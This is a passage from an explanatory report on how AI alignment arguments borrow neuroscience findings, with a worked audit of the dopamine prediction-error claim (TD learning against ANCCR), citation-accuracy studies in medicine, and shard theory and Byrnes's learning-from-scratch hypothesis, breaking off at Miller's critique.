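# Checking neuroscience claims in AI alignment research: expert review, elicitation, registered predictions and adversarial collaboration

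## How alignment arguments use findings about the brain

AI alignment is the problem of making sure AI systems behave in ways humans prefer. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call this problem urgent because people are handing important tasks to AI agents whose speed, scale and opacity make them hard to supervise.

Some alignment researchers look to neuroscience for help. People acquire values (loyalty to friends, a taste for cake) through some process in the brain. A developer who understood that process might copy it, or might at least learn what to expect from a machine that learns in a similar way. Arguments of this kind rely on a borrowed finding, which is a neuroscience result used as a premise about AI systems. Many of the researchers who borrow findings are not neuroscientists, so whether their premises hold up is a practical question. Answering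 it requires some knowledge of which findings they borrow.

### Reward, reinforcement learning and prediction error

For an animal, a reward is an outcome, such as food or water, that makes the animal more likely to repeat the behavior that came before it. In AI, a reward is a number that a program receives when its behavior meets criteria its developers have coded. Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning from rewards, in animals or machines.

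Reward alone does not explain what gets learned. The psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue together with the first, and the rats learned nothing about the second cue. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) credit this result, known as blocking, with establishing that learning depends on violated predictions. The usual measure of the violation is the reward prediction error (RPE), which is the reward received minus the reward expected.

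In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built an algorithm around this idea. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates predictions of future reward from the error between successive predictions. Every situation, or state, has a value V, which is the total reward the learner expects from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. At each step the learner computes the TD error:

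δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward that arrives during the step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The learner adds a fraction of δ to V(current state). In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) give the intuition that if value jumps, and the jump was predictable, the earlier state should have had a higher value.

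Suppose an animal hears a tone, waits through a pause and gets a drop of juice worth 1. γ is 0.9, every value starts at 0, and the animal corrects each value by half the error. On the first trial, the juice produces an error of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of the pause rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from tone to pause produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 before the juice arrives, and the juice produces a smaller error than before, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After many trials, the values settle at 1 for the pause and 0.9 for the tone. The silence before the tone keeps a value of 0 because the animal cannot tell when a tone will come.

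| TD error at each step | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | After long training | After long training, juice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence to tone | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Tone to pause | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause to end | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The prediction error now occurs at the earliest sign of juice rather than at the juice itself. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported a very similar pattern in the dopamine neurons of macaque monkeys. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded cells fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue for reward, did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. The finding appeals to people who reason about AI largely because it links a machine-learning algorithm to real neurons, though neuroscientists still dispute how much of dopamine's activity the algorithm explains.

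### Two arguments that start from the brain

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of where human values come from. They define a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts, and they call such an influence a shard. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile triggering a reward. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it (telling a joke, deciding to visit), and the person develops a "friendship-shard" that inclines them to spend more time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

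The theory makes three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the local wiring of the cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception, language and planning, starts out largely random. The second is that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will experience next. The third is that genetically specified reward circuits in the brainstem and midbrain strengthen whatever thinking led to a reward.

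Pope and Turner give the example of a baby who drinks apple juice from a pouch. They assume that an inborn circuit delivers reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. At first the reward strengthens crude reflexes, such as reaching for a pouch in plain view. Once the baby has some mental model of the room, the reward also strengthens turning round to get the juice behind her. Each time, the reward strengthens the thoughts that were active, and those were about juice. The baby never thought "this will set off my sugar circuit", so the reward could not strengthen that thought. She grows up liking juice, and she would refuse a brain wire that stimulated the circuit directly, since people with such wires presumably drink less juice. Fixed reward circuits have formed her values, but those values are not the same as reward.

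Shard theorists mean this to apply to reinforcement learners in general, and David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* describes a research programme with predictions for trained models as well as humans. If the predictions hold, an AI system that learns from rewards would come to want the things that accompanied reward during training, and would not by default want the reward signal itself.

In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope gave two reasons for studying how humans form values. The modest one is that anyone who hopes to align AI with human values needs to know what those values are. The ambitious one is that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values, as far as possible, by the same process that people do. He compared the task to reproducing a painting. A photograph gets the pixels right, but painting a second picture also reproduces the texture of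 the brushwork and the smell of the paint, even if nobody thought to specify them. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that a camera gives much finer control over anything one can measure. Pope agreed that the analogy fails there, because he sees no engineering alternative to deep learning that works yet.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, claims in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (last revised January 2026) that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume runs algorithms that learn from scratch. By his definition, a part of the brain learns from scratch if its output at first helps the organism no more often than chance would, and becomes useful only through learning within the individual's lifetime. A neural network with random initial weights learns in the same way. He says these parts are the cortex, the striatum beneath it and the cerebellum at the back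 of the head, while the brainstem and hypothalamus do useful work from birth.

Genes may still fix the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the learning rates, so this is not a blank-slate view. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches with an inborn standard for good song but no idea how to sing. It learns to meet that standard by trial and error, and the resulting song is innate in any ordinary sense of the word.

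He offers several kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. Some developmental researchers attribute newborn behaviour almost wholly to the brainstem and neighbouring structures. The cortex looks similar enough from place to place to suggest one learning algorithm with local adjustments. An adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify their individual connections. But he says that most of his confidence comes from having assumed the hypothesis for years while trying to explain facts about the mind, and finding that the explanations keep working. That is a reasonable basis for a private hunch, but it is hard for anyone else to examine.

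This matters for AI safety because it affects how developers can give an AI a goal. Suppose they want an AI to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. If the AI learned everything it knows from scratch, its concept of curing Alzheimer's is somewhere inside a large, unlabelled structure that no human wrote, so they cannot simply write code that refers to it.

The two arguments are less independent than they look. Pope and Turner took their assumption about random wiring from Byrnes, who at the time applied it to the whole telencephalon, the large forward part of the brain that includes the cortex. In July 2024 Byrnes decided that this was too broad and removed the pallidum and the thalamus, which changed his estimate of how much of the brain the assumption covers from 96 per cent to "more than 90". The correction is small and probably doesn't weaken shard theory, but a reader of the 2022 argument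 would have no way to know about it.

### Four links from a brain study to a claim about AI

For a borrowed finding to support a conclusion about AI, four things have to be true:

1. A study reports the result that the argument attributes to it.
2. The result is reliable, so that other researchers would find it again.
3. Specialists accept the interpretation that the argument puts on it.
4. The result transfers: what holds of brains holds of the AI systems in question.

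Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each link in such a chain, given the links before it, should be only about 41 per cent sure of all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

Byrnes's figure of 90 per cent is the share of the brain's volume taken up by the cortex and striatum (about 80 per cent together) and the cerebellum (about 10 per cent). He cites anatomical sources for these volumes, but the claim that these regions learn from scratch is his own hypothesis, and he labels it as one. A later writer who cited the same sources for the statement that "90 per cent of the brain learns from scratch" would be citing them for something they do not report. A literature audit can catch this kind of error by systematically checking whether cited studies support the claims attached to them. It also checks whether the studies themselves are sound and current.

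A study can also report exactly the finding an argument relies on and be wrong. Byrnes found the claim that newborn babies imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue stated as fact in two respected books on child development, then learned that researchers had disputed it for decades. A rival explanation is that babies stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music. An audit that looks for failed replications will find a controversy like this one, but resolving it takes new data, ideally from a registered report, a study that a journal reviews and accepts in principle before anyone collects the data.

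Sometimes an effect is well established but estimates of its size vary. Campbell and colleagues estimated the discount factor from mouse dopamine neurons at 0.53 per second, while two earlier groups had estimated 0.56 and roughly 0.9. This variation matters only for arguments that depend on the rate, not for those that need only the premise that animals discount the future.

Interpretation is harder to check, because the disagreement may not concern any particular result. Byrnes says it is "surprisingly hard to tell" what neuroscientists think of his hypothesis. He counts modellers such as Randall O'Reilly in favour and evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker against, and suspects that most people in the field have never considered the question. One commenter under his post objected that in animals whose eyelids experimenters had kept shut, neurons in the visual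 cortex already respond selectively to the orientation of edges, which looks like inborn structure. Byrnes can accept the same recordings, because he allows for learning before birth, perhaps from waves of spontaneous activity in the retina that stand in for real images.

The useful checks here involve experts. Consulting neuroscientists may reveal an objection that the alignment researcher borrowing a finding did not know about. Structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting, testing and combining experts' probability judgements, can show how divided a field is. When two camps interpret the same data differently, they can run an adversarial collaboration, in which they design a study together and state in advance which results would count against each side.

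The transfer step is the inference from "brains work this way" to "AI systems work, or could be built to work, this way". Neuroscience alone cannot settle it, because the conclusion is about AI systems. On AXRP, Pope based this step on what he called a "startling degree of convergence" between brains and language models. He argued that brains learn mostly by predicting their senses and language models mostly by predicting text, both with a little reinforcement learning on top. The resemblance is real at that level of description, but there can still be many differences in the details. Pope himself noted that reward acts on a brain throughout life, whereas developers have usually added it at the end of a model's training. Researchers have to train language models and examine them to find out whether they develop anything like a friendship-shard. The appropriate check is preregistration, a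 dated public record of predictions and analyses made before the data are seen. In this case, the predictions should be about the behaviour of AI systems.

Byrnes instead applies findings about the brain to "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI with human-level general ability that works on the same principles as the brain. Such a system resembles the brain by definition, so the uncertainty is about whether anyone will build one, which research on the cortex can't answer.

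At the end of his exchange with the commenter, Byrnes asked whether code that did everything useful the cortex does, for the same reasons, might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. The commenter found this conceivable but still maintained that evolution had given the real cortex a head start. They disagreed about the brain but nearly agreed on the weaker claim that matters for AI. Researchers who borrow a claim from neuroscience may find, once they work out which version their argument needs, that it doesn't depend on the contested one.

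### Hypotheses, evidence and critical premises

How much a borrowed finding needs checking depends on how it is used. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, TD learning extends the Rescorla-Wagner model, a theory of animal learning whose faults were apparent from the start. The model did not represent time, and it could not explain why an animal that has repeatedly met a cue without reward is slower to learn about that cue later. Sutton and Barto built on it anyway, and programs using their algorithm learned to play backgammon and chess at master level. Researchers could test the algorithm on these games without first establishing how rats learn.

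Neuroscience served there as a source of hypotheses, which need little checking because a wrong one leads only to a failed experiment. A finding needs more checking when it is offered as evidence for a claim about AI systems that nobody has tested, or that nobody can test until the systems exist. The conclusion then relies on the finding without support from any experiment on a machine, and all four links matter. The same sentence about the brain can be used either way, sometimes within one essay, so a reader has to ask what would happen to the conclusion if the sentence were deleted.

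That question also shows which premises are worth checking. A premise is critical if finding it false would change the argument's conclusion or a decision based on it. A reader can test this by assuming the premise is false and rereading the argument.

Byrnes uses the claim that the cortex learns from scratch in two arguments, but only the second depends on it. The first, which he makes with the example of the Alzheimer's goal, is that developers would have difficulty pointing to a concept inside a deep neural network. They would have this difficulty even if the cortex were full of inborn knowledge, because most such networks start from random weights, so the claim about the brain is only a helpful illustration. The second argument is that scientists might understand the learning parts of the brain well enough for AGI within twenty years, or even five, because a learning algorithm is far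 simpler than the things it learns. Learning from scratch is a critical premise here. If evolution had packed the cortex with specific knowledge, engineers might have to recover much of that too, and the estimate would need to change. Byrnes thinks nothing in this second argument depends on the cortex being uniform.

Shard theory also depends on some of its neuroscience premises more than others. Pope and Turner deliberately leave open what form reinforcement learning takes in the brain. They need reward to strengthen the thinking that led to it, but they don't need dopamine to carry a TD error, so even a successful attack on the dopamine account could leave most of their theory intact. The theory depends more on the premise that the genome cannot write values directly into the cortex. If evolution did install some concern for other people that way, a developer who copied only the learning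 process and a few simple rewards would leave it out. Pope's ambitious plan would then fail because of an unlisted ingredient, which is the kind of failure he adopted the plan to prevent. He accepts in the AXRP interview that the genome specifies some behavioural circuitry outright, but how much it specifies remains an open question. A borrower who can check only one premise of shard theory would do better to check the one about the genome than the dopamine finding.

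## Literature audits, with the dopamine claim as a worked case

Medical researchers have checked the references in their journals since 1985, and their results give some idea of what a literature audit is likely to find. They look for quotation errors, in which a source does not support the claim that cites it. The term covers paraphrases as well as direct quotations, but not clerical slips such as misspelt names.

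### How often citations misstate their sources

In a typical study, one or two researchers pick references at random from a few journals, look up each source and compare it with the sentence that cites it. They count an error as major if the source contradicts the claim or is irrelevant to it. One of the earliest studies found the claim that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, supported by citations to sources that did not mention the syndrome. An error is minor if the main point still holds. For example, a paper checked in the same study reported "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

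Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 of these studies and estimated that 25.4 per cent of references had some error and 11.9 per cent had a major one. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, and estimated the rates at 16.9 per cent for any error and 8.0 per cent for major errors.

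The error rate fell because errors were counted differently, not because authors had become more careful. A paper cites each of its references 1.56 times on average, so dividing errors by references gives a higher figure than dividing them by quotations. The 2025 analysis uses quotations throughout, estimating their number where a study did not report it. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated their original 28 studies this way, the overall rate was 17.0 per cent, and they found no trend since the 1980s. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, had already made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5 per cent.

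The rates behind these averages vary widely. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of different journals could find a rate anywhere between 5 and 46 per cent. Frequently cited journals had only slightly fewer errors, so a journal's prestige is a poor guide to the accuracy of its references. Where two people checked the same references, they usually agreed on what counted as an error, but the one study that reported agreement on minor errors separately found low agreement. The rate for major errors is therefore more reliable. If each reference has an 8 per cent chance of a major error, and the errors are independent, an argument with ten references has about a 57 per cent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57).

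These studies cover only medicine. The misquotation rate could well be higher in alignment research, because much of it appears in blog posts that no journal editor has seen, and alignment researchers who cite neuroscience are reading outside their own field. A claim backed by a misquotation may still be true, because another source may support it. But in a 2020 study of psychiatric papers, Baethge judged that 21 per cent of the wrong quotations were highly important to the citing paper's message and only 5 per cent were negligible.

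### Accurate citations can still mislead

Checking references one at a time misses studies that an author should have cited but didn't. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the literature on the claim that β-amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscle fibres of people with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. He collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that made a statement about this claim and traced the 675 citations between them.

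His comparison covers ten of the papers, all with relevant data of their own. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and the other six weakened it. Three of these six, from independent laboratories, examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although an ordinary biopsy contains thousands of fibres. When later authors cited these ten papers, 94 per cent of the citations went to the four supportive ones. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as those four, so later authors weren't avoiding a research group they disliked.

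Reviews made the imbalance worse. Greenberg counted the chains of citations supporting the claim and found that 95 per cent ran through four reviews from one group, none of which contained new data. Some authors also cited guesses as facts. One paper proposed that certain deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it to support the statement that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations supporting this idea about timing, nine were to papers that contained no statement about timing.

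Greenberg chose the claim for its importance to patients rather than at random, so he can't say how common this kind of distortion is. But he shows that a reader could check dozens of references, find nearly all of them accurate, and still come away with the wrong impression.

Researchers can cite selectively without meaning to. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, the 47th Sir Frederic Bartlett Lecture, a psychologist recalls giving talks in which she cited three twin studies that found a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. A fourth study, from 2005, had not found one. She knew about it and had worked with its authors, but she forgot to mention it for a year or two, and noticed only when she searched the literature for a review. Alignment researchers who rely on the studies they remember are in a weaker position than she was.

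### What automated checkers can do

Language models have made the problem worse in some ways. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who tested seven models and found that the cited sources failed to fully support 50 to 90 per cent of the answers. About 30 per cent of GPT-4o's individual statements had no support in their sources, even with web search. Newer models may do better.

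Models can also invent references. *CiteAudit* (2026) describes a system for checking that a reference exists and that its title, authors and venue are right, while *CiteCheck* (2026) sorts citations into exact matches and those with minor or major faults. *GhostCite* (2026) tested whether 13 language models could tell valid references from invalid ones, giving each model 100 references, half of them invalid. These checks help an editor but do little for someone auditing a borrowed finding, because a real paper with an accurate reference can still fail to support the claim.

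*RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that checks the claims in a manuscript. It picks out each claim, matches it to a reference, retrieves passages from the source and assigns one of four verdicts. In its developers' end-to-end test, the tool attributed 86 per cent of claims correctly and reached the right verdict 71 per cent of the time. A typical paper with around 60 claims takes about 11 minutes.

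At that accuracy, a 60-claim paper would get about 17 wrong verdicts. Baethge and Jergas's overall error rate suggests the same paper would contain about ten real quotation errors. Some of the wrong verdicts are presumably confusions between neighbouring grades, but a user still couldn't accept the output as it stands. It would be sensible to use the tool to suggest which references to read first.

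Language models may be more helpful for recording what a study did. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* also describes 2026 work by Zhang and colleagues, who had GPT-4 Turbo answer eight questions about each of a set of journal articles on weather prediction. Its answers matched those of human checkers 86 to 98 per cent of the time. Questions about a neuroscience study, such as which species it used and how many animals, are similar.

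### The steps of an audit

The errors described so far suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. Split the argument into single claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.
2. Trace each claim to the primary study, meaning the one that collected the data. A review can help to find it but can't stand in for it.
3. Record the species, the task, the number of subjects, what the researchers measured, the size of the effect and the date. The claim should be no broader than this record.
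4. Search for replications and challenges, starting with later papers that cite the primary study. Look on purpose for authors who disagree with it.
5. Grade the support as strong, limited, contested or absent. A second person should grade the claims separately before the two compare notes.

Steps 2 and 3 deal with quotation errors, and step 4 with the selective citation that Greenberg found. The grades are rough, but to assign one the auditor has to say whether a claim is weak because evidence is lacking or because researchers still disagree. Alignment arguments often rely on findings that look settled to people outside neuroscience, and the dopamine claim is a good example.

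### Taking the dopamine claim apart

"Dopamine signals RPE, so the brain learns values by TD learning" is the sort of sentence that fits easily into an essay about AI. It makes at least four claims:

- Dopamine neurons respond to rewards, and to cues for reward, in the pattern of a prediction error.
- They do so generally, whatever the task and wherever in the brain they send their signals.
- The pattern is that of a TD error, and no rival theory accounts for it as well.
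- The brain uses this signal to learn values.

An auditor needs to check how a paper uses the word "values" before checking the neuroscience, because the word means expected reward in TD learning but an influence on decisions in shard theory. Evidence that mice update expected rewards concerns values in the TD sense. A paper that uses this evidence to draw conclusions about loyalty or kindness needs another premise connecting the two senses.

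The evidence for the basic pattern goes back to the macaque recordings that Schultz, Dayan and Montague published in 1997. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, an undated overview apparently from 2024, reports that the monkeys were learning to link a light with a bit of apple or juice, and that independent teams later got the same results in rodents. The support is strong within the limits of the classic experiments, which used highly trained animals and simple tasks.

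The claim that dopamine does this generally is much weaker. Ben Engelhard, Nathaniel Daw and their colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze, and reported in 2019 that some cells responded to visual cues and others to movement. Daw had expected the standard model to explain the data easily. The Transmitter lists other findings that are hard to fit to the model, including cells projecting to the tail of the striatum that respond to threats but not to reward, dopamine release in response to foot shocks, and release in mice that are sitting still. Daw and his colleagues have since proposed that each cell computes a prediction error from its own narrow selection of information, and that the full error appears only across the population. They may be right, but for now a careful author would write "many dopamine neurons" and name the task.

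### The rival theory and its eleven tests

Since December 2022, researchers have openly disputed whether the pattern is a TD error. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed a different account, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. A TD learner predicts what will follow a cue. In ANCCR, an animal that has just experienced something meaningful looks back for its cause, and dopamine signals that the event is worth explaining in this way. *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, an undated essay in The Transmitter from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory, where the model originated, compares this to someone who falls ill after eating at a new restaurant, thinks back over the day and avoids the restaurant from then on.

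A simplified example shows how looking back can produce a prediction. Divide an afternoon into 100 short intervals. A tone sounds in 20 of them, and juice arrives in 10, always just after a tone. Looking back from the juice, the animal finds a tone every time, although only a fifth of all intervals contain one. That is far more than chance, so the tone is a likely cause. Bayes' rule then converts the backward probability into a forward one:

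P(juice | tone) = P(tone | juice) × P(juice) / P(tone) = 1 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5

The real model works with rates of events in continuous time, so it doesn't need to divide the afternoon up at all.

Jeong and colleagues showed in simulations that ANCCR reproduces many of the classic results that had supported prediction errors, including blocking. If both theories predict the 1997 recordings, an audit can't use those recordings to choose between the theories, however often other laboratories replicate the results. The team therefore designed eleven tests for which the theories make different predictions. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core, part of the striatum, because support for the prediction-error account was strongest there.

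The simplest test used mice that had never taken part in an experiment. Drops of sugar solution arrived at random, on average every 12 seconds, with no cue. To see what TD learning predicts, treat the wait between drops as a single state with value V, and let each drop be worth 1. After a drop the mouse goes back to waiting, so the TD error is

δ = 1 + γV − V = 1 − (1 − γ)V

V starts at zero and grows as the mouse learns that sugar appears in this place, so the error should start at 1 and shrink a little. In ANCCR, the response depends on how often the mouse has received sugar before. These mice had never received any, so the response should start low and rise.

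The dopamine response rose in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which suggests that the rise did not come from learning that sugar was worth having. Jeong and colleagues also looked at the gaps between drops. TD predicts a larger response when sugar comes sooner than expected, because it is more surprising, whereas ANCCR predicts a larger response after a long gap. Responses were larger after long gaps, and the effect persisted over more than 800 drops.

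Most of the remaining tests involved a cue that came before the sugar:

| Situation | Prediction they derived from TD learning | Prediction from ANCCR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice learn that a tone precedes sugar | Dopamine response to the tone grows in step with anticipatory licking | Dopamine response grows well before licking | Well before |
| Delay after the tone goes from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the tone shrinks | Little or no change | No significant change |
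| Sugar stops coming | Response to the tone falls to zero as licking stops | Response outlasts the licking | Outlasted it |
| A second tone sounds before the first tone's sugar arrives | Dopamine dips | Smaller but positive response | Smaller but positive |
| Two cues in a row precede sugar | Response grows to the later cue first, then to the earlier | Both grow together at first | Together |
| Dopamine neurons inhibited from the later cue until the sugar | No learning | Learning, but slower | Every mouse learned |

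The team also checked whether the error moved backwards from the reward to the cue during learning, as it did in the earlier example of the tone and the juice, but did not see this. Amo and colleagues, including Naoshige Uchida of Harvard, had reported such a gradual shift earlier in 2022, so the laboratories disagree here about the observation as well as the theory.

Jeong and colleagues write in their abstract that dopamine release conveys "causal associations but not RPE", but they are more careful in the discussion section. There they write that they can't rule out every version of TD learning, because researchers can assume almost anything about how an animal represents its situation. They claim to have refuted versions of TD learning that make conventional assumptions, in one brain region. They expect the same is true elsewhere but haven't shown it. An author who cited the paper for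 "dopamine does not signal prediction errors" would make the kind of quotation error that Baethge and Jergas count.

### One model or a whole class of models

TD learning needs a list of states before it can compute values. The formula for the error does not specify whether a mouse treats the gap between two rewards as one long wait, as a sequence of moments, or as nothing. Each choice leads to different values and so to different predictions. The laboratory that built ANCCR also chose the states it used to derive TD learning's predictions, and defenders of TD learning have objected mainly to those choices.

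Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme, told The Transmitter that his group had run the same tests and found that prediction-error models could explain most of the data, though the group had not published the work at the time. He thought the 2022 experiments might have falsified "a model instance" but fell far short of falsifying the entire class of models. Namboodiri accepted the point but thought it left a problem, because no single version of the model explains all the known results, and the animals presumably use the same algorithm across studies.

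In his laboratory's essay the complaint is sharper. If every success of one version counts in favour of the whole family, and the failure of all known versions never counts against it because someone may yet invent a better one, then no experiment can touch the family. Defenders have a reasonable answer, which is to look for a prediction that every version shares. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an undated essay from Uchida's group, offers one. Whatever the states are, the TD error includes the change in value from one moment to the next. In 2020 the group used virtual reality to teleport mice suddenly closer to a reward or farther from it. Dopamine rose briefly after a jump forward and fell briefly after a jump back, just as a change in value would. (Neuroeconomists have tried to test the whole class at once, using axioms that any prediction-error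 signal must satisfy.)

Jeong and colleagues say ANCCR also reproduces the teleport data. Uchida's group ran Jeong's code and concluded that the output does not match the data. They add that ANCCR has trouble with the dopamine dip after a missing reward, which is deeper when the animal was more certain the reward would come. But they grant that the 2022 experiments produced important data that TD models "may or may not" be able to explain.

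The best direct comparison so far comes from the same group. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained mice to associate an odour, A, with water. Odour A came on 40 per cent of trials and was followed by water 75 per cent of the time. On the other trials, either nothing happened or the mice smelled an odour that meant no water. The researchers then added water on some of the empty trials. For some mice the extra water came without warning, and for others a new odour, C, came before it.

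A common measure of contingency, ΔP, is the probability of reward with the cue minus the probability without it. At first, ΔP for odour A was 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. After the change, two thirds of the trials without odour A gave water with probability 0.75, so the chance of water without A was ⅔ × 0.75 = 0.5, and ΔP fell to 0.25. The fall was the same in both groups because both got the same extra water. If ΔP were all that mattered, both groups should have lost interest in odour A to the same degree.

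The mice that got unannounced water licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it dropped. The mice that got announced water kept licking as before, and their dopamine response fell much less. Qian and colleagues simulated ANCCR with 21,000 combinations of settings, and none produced this pattern. They attribute the failure to the model's first step, which subtracts the average rate of events, because that rate was similar in the two groups.

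Some TD models failed as well. A version with no states between trials predicts no change in either group, and a version with perfect timing predicts a drop in both. The most successful version assumes that after each trial the mouse is unsure whether it is still in an early "wait" period or the next event is about to happen, and that it considers the second more likely as time passes. The response to odour A is the jump in value when the odour appears. Unannounced water can come at any moment near the end of the wait, which raises the value of waiting and makes the jump smaller. Announced water comes a few seconds after odour C, so discounting keeps the value of waiting lower.

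To address the worry that these states, too, were chosen to suit the data, Qian and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict value from the odours and rewards alone, with TD errors as the only feedback. The networks developed internal states much like the ones the researchers had designed by hand, and reproduced the dopamine results. Qian and colleagues concede that the training procedure is not biologically plausible, but the networks make it harder to dismiss the successful states as something only a determined modeller would come up with.

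The experiment counts heavily against ANCCR in its current form, although the dopamine comparison involved only eight mice in one group and five in the other. It does less to answer the 2022 paper. The mice in the 2025 study had been drinking water in the apparatus for days before the extra water arrived, so their behaviour is little help in explaining why the response to sugar rises in a mouse that has never had any. That rise is still hard to explain with TD learning.

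### A circuit that could compute the error

In October 2025 Uchida's team posted the preprint by Campbell and colleagues, whose estimate of the discount factor came up earlier. The researchers stimulated dopamine axons with light after an odour, instead of giving the mice water. D1 neurons, inhibitory cells in the striatum, came to respond to odours that predicted the stimulation, much as they do in ordinary training. When the researchers stimulated the D1 neurons, dopamine neurons fired a burst and then went quiet.

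If D1 activity represents value, this sequence is close to the TD formula. The burst adds the value of the present moment, and the delayed inhibition subtracts the value of the moment before. The same sequence occurred in untrained mice, which suggests that the circuit is in place before learning starts.

Mesa (2026) collected reactions to the preprint in June for *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*. Daw, who was not involved in the work, said it strengthens the prediction-error account. Namboodiri said it does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, since that model also compares the current state with the previous one. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham pointed out that the mice were awake, so other brain regions may have been involved, and that the team had measured facial expressions but not choices. The study had not appeared in a journal when Mesa wrote.

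Evidence that a circuit can compute something doesn't show that it does so whenever an animal learns. Uchida told Mesa that his team doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on TD learning, "or even dopamine".

An auditor should also check which laboratory produced each result. The teleport study, the contingency experiment and the circuit preprint all came from Uchida's laboratory, while ANCCR and its eleven tests came from Namboodiri's. The supportive papers on muscle disease that Greenberg examined also came from the same laboratory, and independent groups could not find what it had reported. Nothing suggests that either dopamine group has made a similar mistake. But a result obtained only by the side it supports deserves less confidence than the 1997 pattern, which many laboratories have found.

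### A claim the evidence supports

The four claims receive different grades. The claim that dopamine neurons show a prediction-error pattern in simple reward tasks has strong support. The claim that they behave this way everywhere has limited support at best, and is false if it means every dopamine neuron. The claim that the signal is a TD error is contested, though the balance of published evidence has moved towards TD learning since 2025. The claim that the brain uses the signal to learn values has limited support if "values" means expected rewards, and no support from the studies in this audit if it means the things people care about.

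An author writing in late 2026 could defend the following version:

> In monkeys and rodents performing simple reward tasks, the responses of many dopamine neurons resemble a TD error. TD models can reproduce many of these responses, given suitable assumptions about how the animal represents its situation, but researchers still dispute some of the results. TD learning is probably one of several ways animals learn to predict reward.

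Many arguments about AI would still hold after the substitution. Shard theory is one example, because ANCCR is also a theory of how animals learn from rewards. An argument that brains and some AI system run the same algorithm is more vulnerable, because the two laboratories disagree about whether the brain runs that algorithm.

### What an audit cannot catch

A literature search misses unpublished results. Paton's reanalysis bore directly on the most important challenge to the dopamine claim, but an auditor who searched the journals for it in 2024 would have found nothing. It became public because a journalist asked him. Other results never become public, particularly when an experiment fails and the researchers see no benefit in writing it up. Joshua Dudman, who works on a rival account of dopamine, told The Transmitter that researchers tend to award grants to people whose theories are compatible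 with their own. If he is right, some experiments that would have produced evidence against the standard model may never have been funded.

Audits also miss what specialists know but don't write down. Anyone can read that ANCCR reproduces the teleport data, but finding a reason to doubt that claim took people who knew what the dopamine traces should look like and were willing to run someone else's code. A paper's methods section will name the sensor and the brain region, but it probably won't mention it if half the field distrusts the sensor.

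Daw had spent years modelling other people's data without handling a mouse, and he told The Transmitter that the simplicity of the standard model had "blinded" him. He changed his view after watching videos of what the mice in Engelhard's maze had seen, which was far richer than he had pictured from the data. Most alignment researchers know these experiments only from papers, and many have less background than Daw had.

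## Consulting neuroscientists and paying for criticism

An alignment researcher who doubts a neuroscience finding can ask a specialist about it. Some specialists have also offered criticism without being asked, and a few have won small prizes for it. Nobody seems to have measured how often such exchanges catch mistakes, so the evidence consists of a few cases.

### Miller's objection to shard theory

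In October 2022 Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, published a long critique of shard theory, which Pope and Turner had set out less than two months earlier. He had written several papers using the methods of behaviour genetics, the study of how genetic differences between people relate to differences in their traits, but did not consider himself a full-time specialist. He criticised the assumption that the local wiring of the cortex starts out largely random. He read it as a mild blank-slate view, in which genes supply a few crude rewards and experience accounts for the rest.

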